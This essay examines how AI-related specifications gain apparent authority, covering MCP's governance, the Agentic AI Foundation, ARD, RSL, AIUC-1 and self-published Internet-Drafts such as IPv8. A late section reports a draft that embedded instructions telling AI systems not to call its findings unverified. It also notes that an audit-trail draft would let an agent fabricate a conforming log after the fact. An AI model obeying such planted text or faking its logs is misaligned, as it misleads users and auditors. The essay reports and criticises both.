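MCP had no formal governance model until July 2025, eight months after its release. The current arrangement divides power between the project and the foundation that hosts it.

| Group | Who belongs to it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lead maintainers | Two people, both Anthropic employees | Can veto any decision in the project; appoint and remove core maintainers |
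| Core maintainers | The two leads and six others | Vote on changes to the specification |
| Foundation's governing board | One person from each platinum member, at most eight, and one for all gold members | Budget, membership, approval of new projects |
| Foundation's technical committee | One person from each platinum member | Requirements for new projects and review of proposals to join |

The Agentic AI Foundation's board does not approve the text of MCP. Individual projects keep "full autonomy over their technical direction", according to the project's announcement of the donation, so joining the foundation does not mean agreeing to the protocol. Mazin Gilbert, the foundation's executive director, spoke of "a clear consensus" when announcing new members, but meant that organisations in many industries want open protocols, which is a much weaker claim than consensus on a particular specification.

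Anyone may propose a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under its *SEP Guidelines*, the proposer first persuades one of the project's working groups to sponsor the proposal and builds a working prototype. The core maintainers then accept the proposal, reject it or return it with comments at a fortnightly meeting. The proposer must record any objections. A proposal that finds no sponsor within 180 days becomes dormant, though the proposer can revive it. The core maintainers also set the project's priorities, and under their roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), proposals outside the priority areas face a longer queue and "a higher bar for justification".

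Much of MCP's process resembles that of the IETF, which also has open working groups and values running code. The two differ most in how they handle objections. An IETF working group has to answer an objection, and the objector can appeal to people outside the group. In MCP, an author can appeal to the core maintainers if a working group's leader closes a proposal. However, the lead maintainers make the final decision, and the published rules provide no appeal to anyone outside the project. An author whose proposal fails may revise it or write a competing one.

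Bucknall and colleagues describe a dispute from April 2026 that shows the difference. OX Security reported that MCP's official kits start a local server by passing a command from a settings file straight to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who could change the file could run any program. One proposed fix would have allowed applications to start only servers they had verified. Anthropic replied that the kits' behavior was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol relies on a trustworthy settings file, which application developers are responsible for protecting. The project then clarified this in its security policy.

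Anthropic had a reasonable case. An attacker who can edit settings on someone's computer can often do a lot of harm anyway, and the fix would have broken the way every existing server of this kind starts. OX Security got an answer, which is part of what the IETF would require, but no independent body could judge whether the answer was good enough.

### Lead maintainers for life

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's "contributor ladder", which defines its roles, describes the lead maintainer's post as "a lifetime appointment reserved for project founders", though leads can step down. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two inventors, now has emeritus status. David Soria Parra, the other inventor, remains a lead. In April 2026 the project named Den Delimarsky, who works at Anthropic and previously worked at Microsoft, as the second lead (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When one lead leaves,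 the rules let the remaining lead choose the successor without a vote by contributors.

The same rules reserve no seats for companies, and maintainers keep their places if they change employers. But Bucknall and colleagues found that everyone in MCP's leadership worked for one of the foundation's eight platinum members. Nick Cooper of OpenAI, for example, is a core maintainer and also sits on the foundation's governing board. Anthropic's competitors therefore have votes on the specification, but two Anthropic employees can overrule them.

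Bucknall and colleagues also write that only two people can decide to make MCP more accountable. This slightly overstates the power of the two lead maintainers. Under the current Model Context Protocol governance rules, only they can propose an amendment, so they can block any reform. But two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve an amendment, so even if both leads vote in favour, at least four of the other six have to agree. The Linux Foundation entity that legally holds the project must agree too. The leads can also remove core maintainers, however, which makes the approval vote a weaker safeguard.

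### The Agentic AI Foundation and its sister foundations

The Agentic AI Foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects. According to its membership page, platinum members pay $350,000, or $370,000 if they don't already belong to the Linux Foundation, and all eight platinum places are taken. Gold members pay $200,000 or $220,000 and together elect one person to represent them on the board. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $95,000, depending on their size and whether they already belong to the Linux Foundation. Universities, charities and public bodies can join free as associates, without a vote.

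The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported that it had 305 members by 22 October 2026. Its newest associate members included Mozilla and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). As an associate, NIST has less formal say in the foundation than Bloomberg, a platinum member.

Bucknall and colleagues compared the foundation with two others inside the Linux Foundation. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation hosts Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts a popular toolkit for building AI models.

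| | Agentic AI Foundation | Cloud Native Computing Foundation | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seats for gold members | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Board seats for silver members | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Other board seats | None | Four, two of them for developers whom the projects elect | Two, one of them for associate members |
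| Limit on platinum members | Eight | None | None |

For the Agentic AI Foundation's first three years, any platinum member that contributed a project can veto charter changes, new projects and increases to the limit on platinum members. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this veto and found no equivalent in the other two foundations. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation has a separate board for organisations that use its software but don't sell it.

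This comparison is more informative than the one with the IETF, because all three foundations belong to the same parent and raise money from companies in similar ways. Even if the IETF's model is impractical for a young commercial technology, that would not explain why silver members get no seat here when they do elsewhere.

The projects also differ in who leads them. Active contributors to Kubernetes elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. PyTorch has a lead maintainer with powers much like those in MCP, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

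David Nalley of Amazon, who chairs the board, defends the foundation as open. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), he cites, among other evidence, technical committee meetings that anyone can watch and working groups that members of every tier can join. He also credits the move to the foundation with making MCP Apps possible. Anthropic and OpenAI designed this extension together to let tools show charts and forms inside a chat.

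The joint work on MCP Apps shows that two fierce competitors can merge their designs in this setting. It is weaker evidence about the foundation's effect, since the extension came out only seven weeks after the foundation's launch and some of the cooperation probably began before the launch. Outsiders can follow the committee's work by watching its public meetings, but this gives them no right to an answer.

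### The argument from use to legitimacy

Bucknall and colleagues argue against treating wide use as a substitute for agreement, as people do when they call MCP a standard because of its download figures. They note that MCP's own stewards describe it as becoming critical infrastructure. Decisions about such infrastructure affect the public, so it matters who makes them and whether anyone can hold those people to account. In MCP, a few employees of a few companies decide, and contributors can't remove them. If the protocol does become critical infrastructure while governed this way, its leaders' authority will rest mainly on how quickly people adopted it.

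Bucknall and colleagues worry that the leads could use this power to favour their employer's models, hold back features that help a competitor, or refuse a security measure that would be expensive for the companies involved. They don't accuse anyone of having done so.

The premise about infrastructure is the least certain. MCP is a text, and each server runs separately, so it can't go down like a power grid. Its risks come from flaws that every server inherits and changes that everyone has to follow. Developers of AI agents already depend on MCP in this way, but most of the public doesn't yet, and the paper's conclusion is conditional on the protocol reaching that position.

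The claim that MCP's technical choices affect the public has better support. The November 2026 roadmap includes work on how an agent should prove it is acting for a user who isn't present, and on limiting what its sub-agents may do. Those rules will influence who can read a person's files and whether that person can refuse. The project plans to coordinate this work with the IETF's OAuth and WIMSE groups, so some of it may go through a process in which outsiders can appeal.

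The claim that control is concentrated mostly holds, subject to the qualification about amendments. The contributor ladder warns of "organizational capture" and requires new members to have sponsors from two different organisations, unless a core or lead maintainer sponsors them. Disputes in working groups go to a core maintainer with no shared employer. These rules make it harder for a company to fill the lower ranks with its staff, but they don't apply to the lead maintainers.

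*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) views the foundation more favourably, arguing that the number of members matters less than a neutral institution taking over the governance of agent protocols early on. The donation did change MCP's legal position, since changes to the governance rules now need approval from outside Anthropic and the specification stays under an open licence. But the neutrality applies mainly to the institution hosting the protocol, because the same people kept control of the text. The project's announcement of the donation reassured developers that "for MCP little changes".

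### Speed and the freedom to leave

Defenders of MCP's arrangement can reply that a small group works faster, and the record supports them. MCP had its fifth release within about twenty months, less time than a single IETF standard usually takes. A small group can also keep a design coherent, which is the stated reason in the contributor ladder for limiting the number of core maintainers. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated power might improve security if the leaders use it to push through unpopular fixes.

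But the features they criticise have little to do with speed. A rule that lets core maintainers remove a lead, like the one PyTorch has, would rarely be used and would not delay an ordinary vote. Giving silver members a seat on a board that doesn't touch the specification would not slow work on the specification either. MCP's development has also begun to slow as more firms depend on it. The project moved its next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027 and adopted a six-month cycle, with a cut-off for changes two and a half months before each release.

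Another reply is that unhappy users can leave, because MCP's licence lets anyone copy the specification and develop it differently. Bucknall and colleagues think a rival is unlikely to succeed, because a protocol is useful mainly when others use it and the companies most able to back an alternative already support MCP. They add that the reply applies only to contributors, although people who never contribute also have an interest in how MCP works.

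Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, look at what happened when users of earlier technologies tried to leave. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of how extensions work in Chrome. The redesign did not ban ad blockers, but it gave them a more limited replacement for the function they had used to inspect and cancel requests as a page loaded. Google cited security and performance, and developers still dispute how much blocking ability users lost. The full version of the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works on Firefox, so people can leave, but only by changing browsers.

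Their study of email is even more relevant to the argument from use. Spam filters got much better, while people lost most of their organised ability to challenge how the filters worked. A technology can therefore serve its users well and still leave them without a way to object. Gamba and colleagues see a similar pattern forming around MCP, where organisations representing users have no formal standing, but think there is still time to change it.

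Being free to stop using a specification gives some protection, but mostly to large companies. Google or Microsoft could credibly threaten to develop a rival version of MCP, and Anthropic has to take that into account. A small firm with one MCP server has to use whatever protocol its customers use, and a patient whose records pass through that server has no say in which protocol it uses.

MCP is therefore a very successful de facto standard, but still a proposal. Developers have good reason to build on it anyway. The download figures don't show whether its designers took account of the people its rules affect.

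### Agentic Resource Discovery

Large companies can also back a specification before many people use it. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), for example, is a draft specification meant to help AI agents find tools the way search engines help people find web pages. An organisation describes its tools on its own website, search services index the descriptions, and an agent asks those services for what it needs. Southern (2026), in *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*, reported in June that a coalition including Google, Microsoft and GitHub had published the draft.

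Version 0.91 of the *ARD Specification*, which Bu, Guha and Smith published on 26 August 2026, is labelled "Proposal" directly under its title. Bu works at Google and Smith at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Green (2026) was less careful about ARD's status in *AI Agent Standards*, which listed it with MCP and two other protocols as "standards" in July, less than a month after Southern's report.

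The companies behind ARD run search engines and software platforms that could adopt it, which makes wide use more likely. Their backing is only weak evidence that it works well. The August version changed how the specification describes tools but kept older descriptions valid.

### llms.txt and Really Simple Licensing

Some specifications work only if two groups adopt them, and adoption by one group can be mistaken for success. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, proposed llms.txt in September 2024. It is a plain-text file in which a website lists its most useful pages for language models, with short descriptions. Howard published the proposal on a website, not through a standards body.

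Many sites now have an llms.txt file, including the Agentic AI Foundation's. MCP's documentation also has a note at the top of its pages that directs readers to the site's llms.txt as an index. An AI agent that opens a page will probably follow the note, so the file can be useful to agents that are already on a site.

It is much less clear that AI companies' crawlers look for the file on their own, and the number of sites that publish it doesn't show whether they do. In 2025 John Mueller of Google said that no AI service had announced that it used llms.txt. He compared the file to the keywords tag, an old way for site owners to describe their own pages, which search engines learned to ignore. Companies can change what their crawlers read without telling anyone, so a site owner would need to check the server's logs for recent requests.

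Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is also hard to classify as a standard or a proposal. It lets publishers attach machine-readable terms to their web pages, such as a fee each time an AI company collects a page. It appeared in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Yahoo and Medium, among others. That December, its promoters released version 1.0 and presented it as an official industry standard.

RSL's own organisation, not the IETF, W3C or ISO, called it "official". Its early backers were mainly publishers and web companies, which would receive the payments. Kelley's proposal on AI training preferences has the opposite bias, because its backers are AI developers. Each lacks agreement from the side it would burden most. Publishers can still use RSL to state their terms clearly, but that doesn't show that any AI company has agreed to pay.

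### AIUC-1, a certification scheme with an owner

A company can also write requirements and build a business around checking them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, insures businesses against failures of AI agents. It wrote AIUC-1, which it calls a standard for AI agents and which sets requirements for security, safety, reliability and data protection. Outside experts contribute, but the company owns the text and decides on its regular updates.

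Independent audit firms, the first of which was Schellman, check products against AIUC-1. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which owns AIUC-1, approves the auditors. For ISO/IEC 42001, these roles are split among national bodies, certification firms and accreditation bodies. A company that objects to an AIUC-1 requirement can complain to the owner, but has no national body to take up its objection.

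The scheme has the advantage of including technical tests of the agent, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not require. The insurer also has an incentive to make the tests demanding, because it loses money if agents that pass them go on to cause expensive failures. But it wants to sell more policies too, which is a reason to keep the tests easy enough for customers to pass.

An AIUC-1 certificate is evidence that an outside firm tested a product against a published list of requirements, but not that the industry, users or regulators agreed on the list. A buyer should ask for the version and the test results.

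## How an unendorsed document comes to look official

Few readers check how a specification was developed. An engineer or journalist usually judges one by its layout, its web address and the names on it. An author can supply most of these without anyone else's agreement, and the systems that store and copy documents add others automatically.

### Perceived legitimacy

The sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy in 1995 as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by shared norms. A specification has *perceived legitimacy* when readers believe people ought to follow it, whether or not the procedure that produced it supports that belief.

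Three things can each make it reasonable to believe that a specification is official: who could help write it (participation), whether a body approved it under published rules (procedure), and whether it works (results). A specification can have one without the others. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gets good results, though a handful of people control its text. Anyone can join a W3C Community Group, but W3C does not approve the group's reports. Office Open XML passed an ISO/IEC ballot, but its critics thought the process had been rushed. An individual's draft may convince readers without having any of the three.

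Suchman also described a kind of legitimacy in which people accept something with little evaluation because it fits a pattern they already understand. A document that looks like an internet standard can gain this acceptance before anyone reads past the first page.

### The IPv8 draft of April 2026

*Internet Protocol Version 8 (IPv8)* (Thain, 2026) is the best-documented recent example. Published in April 2026, it proposed a new version of the protocol that carries data across the internet. It is not an AI specification, although Thain used AI to write it. The draft, its source file, the IETF's record of it and much of the argument that followed are public, so outsiders can check every step.

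Computers on the internet find each other by numerical addresses. The older format, IPv4, allows about four billion, and the central registry handed out its last blocks in 2011. The IETF's successor is IPv6, currently defined in RFC 8200, *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification* (Deering and Hinden, 2017). IPv6 is a full Internet Standard, but many networks still run both versions. Thain's proposal would keep IPv4 addresses and put a second number in front of each one, like an area code, to show which network it belongs to. It would also move logins, logging, time-keeping and several other services onto a pair of servers in each part of a network. Thain describes the design as "100% backward compatible" with existing equipment.

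According to The Stack's *IPv8*, Thain wanted to build a ready-made internet server and found it easier to extend the existing protocol than to use IPv6. He wrote the proposal within five days, with help from AI, while on medical leave. Version 02, dated 17 April, is 30 pages long, and its abstract lists nine companion drafts on subjects from routing to Wi-Fi.

Engineers reacted quickly and mostly with scorn. Andrew Palardy asked on an IETF mailing list whether it was an April Fools' joke. The day version 02 appeared, subscribers to an internet history list, including Ricker (2026), in *IPv8*, were already enjoying a verdict from someone they called only "Brian", that the community should not waste time on such proposals. On 29 April Thain told NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, "I'm the creator of IPv8. It's not a hoax." Måns Nilsson replied that it was bad nevertheless. Nilsson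 argued that networks adopting IPv8 would have to run three versions side by side, which was embarrassing for a draft that criticises running two. Another participant, who worked for one of the largest US networks, asked which manufacturers or operators planned to build it, and someone else answered that nobody of consequence did.

These engineers could judge the design on its merits, but most readers can't. A reader without a background in networking would have found a clear abstract, a real problem and a long, detailed text, and would have had to rely on outward signs to decide how seriously to take it.

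As of May, the IETF's database listed the document as an individual draft that no working group had adopted. Version 02 expired on 19 October 2026.

### The host's name and web address

Thain's draft is on the IETF's website, as every Internet-Draft is, and people describe this in ways that suggest the IETF made a decision about it. The Stack's headline fairly called it a lone engineer's proposal, but the article reported that the IETF "accepted the work as an individual contribution," which it does with any draft in the right format. The article also quotes a participant on the IETF's mailing list asking, "How quickly can we reject this?", although there was nothing to reject because no group had taken the draft up.

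One commenter on a discussion site wrote that "IETF has published a draft" sounds official but means about as much as saying that Wikipedia has published an article. Even that comparison overstates the draft's standing, because other people can correct or delete a Wikipedia article, while only the author of an individual draft decides what it says.

The IETF warns readers with a "not endorsed" notice, which its database shows above individual drafts such as Kelley's. Commenters used this notice to correct others in April. But the notice appears only on the web page, not in the draft itself. The IETF requires every draft to include a different paragraph, which begins, "Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force." Someone who doesn't know the system could easily take that as a claim of ownership. The paragraph also says that other groups may distribute drafts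 too, and that it is inappropriate to cite one except as work in progress.

The difference matters because other institutions keep copies of drafts on their file servers, including KAIST in South Korea, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Brazil's domain registry. A person or program that finds a draft there gets the sentence about the IETF's working documents but not the notice, and the address may also include a university's name.

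Web addresses can also mislead careful readers. In *IP Version Clarification and IPv8*, the networking company CellStream tried to work out the status of Thain's draft from its web address, and thought the word "archive" was odd for something so new. The IETF archives every draft, so the word doesn't indicate status, but CellStream was right to be suspicious.

### The house format

RFC 8200 and Thain's draft look almost the same at first glance. Both have the name of the IETF or an IETF group in the top left corner and the author on the right, followed by a title, an abstract, a section called "Status of This Memo" and a copyright notice that names the IETF Trust. The Trust holds the IETF's intellectual property, and the same notice appears in every submission.

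The differences are a few words long. Deering and Hinden's RFC has the line "Request for Comments: 8200", the label "Standards Track" and, because it is a full standard, the number "STD: 86". Thain's draft has the same label with the word "Intended" in front of it. The status notes differ most. The note in RFC 8200 records IETF consensus and approval, as the one in RFC 9309 does, while the note in Thain's draft is the boilerplate paragraph about working documents.

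The format also includes capitalised words such as "MUST" and "SHALL", which RFC 2119 defines. An author can adopt them by copying in a short paragraph that refers to it. A "MUST" sets a condition for conforming to a specification, but does not oblige anyone to conform. The headings "Mandatory Routing Protocols" and "Deprecated Routing Protocols" in Thain's table of contents similarly suggest an authority that the document lacks. Any author can put "deprecated" in a heading, but to deprecate a protocol is to retire it officially, which only the IETF can do for its own standards.

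Engineers can test a "MUST" in a network protocol by connecting two machines to see if they work together. The wording has since spread to subjects where no such test exists. *Universal AI Ethics and Moral Framework (UAEMF)* (Reilly, 2026) uses the same capitals for moral duties, such as that a system "MUST NOT treat a person solely as an input to an optimization." Many people would agree with the principle, but the capitals make it look like a technical requirement. Reilly marks several of the framework's positions as contested, which the capitals can't show.

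### Labels that the author fills in

An author writes an Internet-Draft as a source file with fields for its status, and the IETF's database keeps a separate record. For version 02 of the IPv8 draft, the two records differed on every point below.

| Field | Source file | IETF's database |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | IETF | None |
| Intended status | Standard | None |
| Consensus | True | Unknown |
| Working group | Internet Area Working Group | None ("individual") |

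The draft lists the Internet Area Working Group in its top left corner, where readers would expect to see who produced it. This is a real IETF group, but it had not adopted the draft.

The "true" in the consensus field had no visible effect, because software uses that field to choose the status note for a finished RFC. But a program that read the source file instead of the database would wrongly record that the document had consensus.

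None of this shows that Thain meant to mislead anyone. The file begins with a comment naming Mmark, a tool that converts plain text into the IETF's format, and authors who use such tools often start from a template or an older file. The weakness is in the format, which lets an author enter these values before anyone else has read the document.

Some of the labels are software defaults. When an author names no group, the IETF's formatting software has traditionally printed "Network Working Group" in the corner of the first page. No current IETF group has that name, but it appears on several of the AI drafts discussed below.

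In March 2026, Reilly headed the earliest version of his ethics framework "Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF)", the same words that appear in the corner of RFC 8200. By August he had removed them, explaining in the list of changes that the framework "is an individual submission with no IETF stream." Few authors publish such a correction, but saved copies of the March version still have the old heading.

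An author can also call a document a standard in its title. Hillier (2026) subtitled the draft *AI Governance Verified* "A Cryptographic Verification Standard for Agentic AI Governance in Regulated Industries" and calls it "this standard" throughout. Its intended status is Informational, so it would not be an IETF standard even if it became an RFC.

Version numbers can make a draft look finished. A company that passes Hillier's checks receives a record stating that it conforms to "version 1.0" of the standard, but the text that defines those checks is revision 01 of a draft. The abstract of *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (2025) presents "version 1.0" of a framework for governing autonomous AI agents and calls it technically enforceable. The IETF's database lists AIGA as an expired draft, last revised on 2 November 2025.

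### Citation data

The IETF's website provides a reference for each draft that researchers can paste into their bibliography software. The entry for Thain's draft names the IETF as both "institution" and "publisher". It also lists the document type as "Internet-Draft" and adds the note "Work in Progress", as RFC 2026 requires.

The entry is accurate, since the IETF does publish the file in the sense of putting it online. But a journal's style or a hurried writer may drop the type and the note, leaving Thain, "Internet Protocol Version 8 (IPv8)", Internet Engineering Task Force, 2026. Every word of that is correct, yet a reader would take it for a reference to an IETF standard. The institution named for a technical report is normally the organisation that produced it, and the publisher of a book is the company that chose to print it, but the IETF neither produced this document nor selected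 it for publication.

Reference lists can also make a draft look official. Hillier's draft has a list of *normative references*, the documents a reader needs in order to apply it. The list includes ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, and two RFCs. A second list includes a draft on supply-chain transparency that an IETF working group has adopted and two of Hillier's own drafts that no working group has adopted. All of these entries follow the same format. The references show that Hillier used or knew of these documents, but not whether ISO, NIST or the EU knew of Hillier's draft.

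Indexes have a similar effect, though they can also correct it. An index of drafts from April 2026 lists Reilly's ethics framework directly after a proposal about congestion control in a widely used internet protocol, and two places before one on "Metadata for Called Folk Dances". A reader who sees the entries around it will get a fair idea of how drafts enter the list, but a search result shows only the one entry.

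### References to laws and ISO numbers

AI governance drafts often cite laws and certifiable standards, which suggests that following the draft will help a company comply. An Internet-Draft on audit trails for AI agents, draft-sharif-agent-audit-trail, is a good example because AgenticRail, a company whose product keeps such records, has described the draft's references and gaps in detail. In *IETF Agent Audit Trail*, written for the company, Cowper (2026) lists the draft's references to Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, to ISO/IEC 42001, and to two security schemes, SOC 2 and PCI DSS.

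The draft specifies a log that records every action by an agent in eleven required fields, such as the time, the agent's identity and the outcome. One field holds a hash of the previous record. If someone later changes a record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record, so an auditor can detect the change.

Cowper calls this a "draft standard", but it was not one in either the IETF's old sense or the EU's legal sense. Cowper also writes that companies that follow it will have "a schema that regulators and auditors will recognise", but names no regulator that has recognised it.

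The same article gives good reasons for doubt. The draft does not require an agent to write its records before it acts, so an agent could finish all its work and then produce from scratch a complete, correctly linked log that would still conform. Cowper thinks this falls short of what Article 12 requires. The article also notes that the AI Act requires companies using high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months, while the draft sets no period. A company could therefore follow the draft, which cites the AI Act, and still break the Act.

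A law or official decision can give a document legal effect by citing it, as the Commission did for EN 18286, but a document that cites a law shows only which law its author had in mind. The standard to wait for on logging is the one the Commission has requested from CEN and CENELEC. The version of the audit trail draft that Cowper described was set to expire on 29 September 2026.

Hillier's draft defines eight areas of AI governance, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems and responding to incidents, and three levels of maturity. An approved "Issuing Partner" checks a company's evidence against these areas and levels and issues a signed record, whose hash goes onto a public ledger. Hillier writes that the scheme "sits beneath" ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework and supplies the proof that they imply but do not deliver. He also maps its areas to Articles 14 and 50 of the AI Act.

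Hillier sets fair limits on the draft by stating that the cited frameworks take precedence in any conflict, that the AI Act remains the authority on legal compliance, and that the text "does not address the correctness or safety of the AI Systems being governed." The claim about ISO/IEC 42001 is harder to accept, because accredited auditors already issue certificates for that standard. Those certificates lack the monthly, cryptographic form Hillier wants, but a buyer can check them.

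Hillier's scheme also depends on what the draft calls a "protocol operator", which appoints the issuing partners. These partners must accept the operator's code of conduct and its terms for their market. The scoring method is outside the draft's scope. Another company therefore could not issue its own records using the draft alone, whereas it could write a crawler using RFC 9309. Hillier posted the current version on 24 July 2026, and it expires on 25 January 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

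### Press releases and self-chosen names

VeritasChain, based in Tokyo, calls itself the VeritasChain Standards Organization but promotes its specification outside any standards body. Its VeritasChain Protocol (VCP) uses linked hashes, like the audit trail draft, to record what automated trading systems do. Any group can choose such a name, whether or not it lets affected parties take part, object or appeal. VeritasChain is not one of the standards bodies that EU law recognises.

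VeritasChain Standards Organization's press release *VSO Submits VCP v1.0 to Nineteen Regulatory Authorities Across Thirteen Jurisdictions* announced that the group had sent the protocol to authorities in places including the United States, the EU, Singapore and Brazil. It describes VCP as designed to address the AI Act's logging rules and the EU's rules on timestamps in financial trading. A further release from VeritasChain raised the total to 58 regulators in 43 jurisdictions.

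Anyone can send a document to a regulator. The releases count the recipients but report no reply, review or decision from any of them. The later one accurately calls the submissions "informational", but its headline says that VeritasChain "confirms submissions to 58 regulators globally". A reader who knows that companies submit drugs or financial products to regulators for approval could easily mistake this for the same process.

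Both releases make other claims of this kind. One says that two unnamed "Tier-1 global professional services networks" have begun to refer to VeritasChain's benchmark. It calls the benchmark "official", as the promoters of Really Simple Licensing did with their specification. It also mentions two research papers on Zenodo, where researchers can post work without peer review. The other announces a first successful integration, which took place in a test environment under VeritasChain's own early access programme.

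The group also publishes a disclaimer. At the end of the release about nineteen regulators, a note says that the group's certification covers technical conformance only and "does not imply financial, business, or regulatory endorsement." A careful reader will find and understand this, but the headline and the number of regulators come first, and a news summary is most likely to repeat those.

VCP remains a proposal. It may be a good design, and a record that nobody can secretly edit would be useful to a financial regulator, but the press releases provide no independent evidence of whether the design is good.

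### Permanent identifiers and timestamps

Reilly's ethics framework has two marks that drafts usually lack. The first is a DOI, the type of permanent identifier that journals give their articles, but Zenodo assigns one to anything a user uploads. The second is a timestamp in the Bitcoin blockchain, the currency's public ledger. A service recorded a hash of the file there in March 2026, so anyone can check that the file existed by then and has not changed since.

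Both marks are real and work as designed, but neither involves a reviewer. Reilly says he uses them because organisations often quietly soften their ethics statements and then pretend that nothing has changed. He added a warning to the August version that "permanence of a statement is not evidence of its correctness." He also warns that companies can cite a framework as evidence of responsibility while ignoring it, and that one with a permanent record is easier to cite than most.

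That version also narrows the claim in the title. Reilly now explains that "universal" means several moral traditions support the same practical requirements for different reasons. Working alone, Reilly consulted those traditions and did not negotiate the text with their members. Reilly is candid about this, but a reader who sees only the title, the DOI and the IETF's address would not know it. The current version expires on 26 February 2027.

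### News reports and search tools

The oldest evidence of this misreading is a joke draft, *Just because it's an Internet-Draft doesn't mean anything... at all* (Kumari, 2025), which Kumari began in 2014. It claims that the ancient Egyptians built pyramids to sharpen razors, and it requires protocols to send one another a warning about eel-bearing Atlanteans. Yet it has the usual layout, the IETF Trust's copyright notice, the paragraph about "MUST" and the label "Standards Track".

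The introduction is serious. Kumari complains that people in press reports and on mailing lists too often point to a draft and conclude that "the IETF thinks" something. He writes that explaining how consensus works had not helped much, so he wrote a draft that plainly represents nobody's views. Later revisions added a warning against the phrase "the IETF is considering", at the suggestion of John Klensin, another participant. A working group can consider adopting a draft, and the steering group can consider approving one, but the IETF as a whole does not consider a document merely because somebody has posted it.

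Kumari gives no examples or counts, so his draft is weak evidence of how common the mistake is. It is better evidence of how long the mistake has lasted, because the draft had reached revision 23 by October 2025 and its introduction still described the same problem. AI tools did not create the confusion over drafts, but they make it much easier to produce drafts that people can misread. Thain asked the operators' list whether anyone should "build an ietf standard in 2026 with out llm."

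Search tools now repeat drafts too, without a journalist's involvement. Reilly reported a small test of this in *Evaluation Methodology for AI Machine-Readable Ethics Directives* (2026). On 8 April 2026 he posted a draft that proposed adding instructions for AI systems to IETF documents. About two hours later he asked Google AI Mode, which writes answers from the web pages it finds, about the proposal and a term he had coined. The answer named Reilly as the author, described the idea much as he had, and cited the IETF's database as a source. A second query the next morning gave a fuller answer.

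In the April version of the report, Reilly presented this as the first documented case of instructions in a document changing an AI system's answers. The draft included instructions to AI systems not to describe the findings as "unverified, theoretical, or anecdotal", because they were "documented in a formal IETF Internet-Draft." The author used the document's place of publication as evidence for its content, but the IETF had not checked the findings, and "formal" described only the file's format.

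Reilly withdrew all of this in August. In the revised version, he explains that he tested one search tool with two questions, scored the answers himself, and had no comparison document without the instructions. The tool had probably just repeated the only source on a new term. A related draft from August, *AI Machine-Readable Ethics Directive (AIMED) for IETF Documents*, now treats instructions that promote their own author as a violation, because such text "borrows credibility" from the convention around it.

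Someone who invents a term and defines it in an Internet-Draft may, within hours, be the only source a search tool can find for it. A person who then asks the tool about the term gets the inventor's own description, with a citation to the IETF's website. This result comes from one tool on two days, and such tools change often. But the tool doesn't have to make an error for this to happen, because the description and the citation are both accurate. The answer just omits that nobody other than the author had agreed to the text.

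Reilly's correction also shows that a claim is hard to retract. The Brazilian registry's server still holds the April version, including its instructions to AI systems. Reilly asks any system that retained those instructions to disregard them, but he cannot know which systems did.

These cases show how a proposal can pass for a standard, but not how often readers make the mistake. Many of the people who commented on the IPv8 proposal recognized immediately that it was not a standard, but they were mostly network engineers. A procurement officer or a legislator's assistant would have less knowledge to judge it by.

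### Authors who state the status plainly

Some authors who use the IETF's name make their document's status clear. In *AID is now an IETF Internet-Draft*, Nemethi (2026) announced a draft for Agent Identity and Discovery (AID), a way for an organisation to publish the location of its AI agents in the domain name system, the internet's address book. Nemethi describes the submission as "individual, not adopted by any working group." Developers had been using AID since 2025, and the draft put the existing specification into the IETF's format without changing any requirements.

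Nemethi also said he chose the timing because the IETF was meeting in Shenzhen that week, with side meetings on how agents find each other, and he wanted AID to be available for discussion. Internet-Drafts are meant for this purpose. He added that AID did not depend on the IETF adopting it, because it already worked.

Even so, the headline "AID is now an IETF Internet-Draft" is easy to misread on its own. It is true, and a reader who knows the terms will understand it, but someone who knows only that the IETF makes standards will probably think the IETF has endorsed AID. The post makes the draft's status clear near the end, but a link shared on social media usually carries only the headline.

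The AID team also asked the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which keeps the internet's official registries, to reserve the label "_agent" for this use. Nemethi considered the reservation more important than the draft. IANA's experts would review the request before approving it, which is more outside scrutiny than a draft gets. But they would check only that the label is properly defined and that a real protocol uses it. An entry would be good evidence that AID exists and that its label won't clash with another, but not that the IETF prefers AID to the competing designs.

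## Whether open submission should be restricted

Posting an Internet-Draft requires only a file in the right format. Until recently, writing one also took days or weeks, which put off people who weren't serious. AI tools have removed most of that work, and during 2026 IETF participants began to argue about whether the organisation needs another deterrent.

### The argument for a higher barrier

The argument for restricting open submission begins with how easy it has become to produce a plausible draft. Thain wrote the IPv8 proposal in five days with AI help, and experienced participants use the same tools. In February, Orie Steele told the IETF's general mailing list that a team had used "A LOT of AI" on a draft from a recent hackathon, adding "and I think it shows."

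When drafts took a lot of work to write, a long and detailed one was some evidence that its author had thought about the subject, which helped readers decide what to read. Length and fluency are no longer much evidence of that, so somebody has to read a draft to find out whether it is any good.

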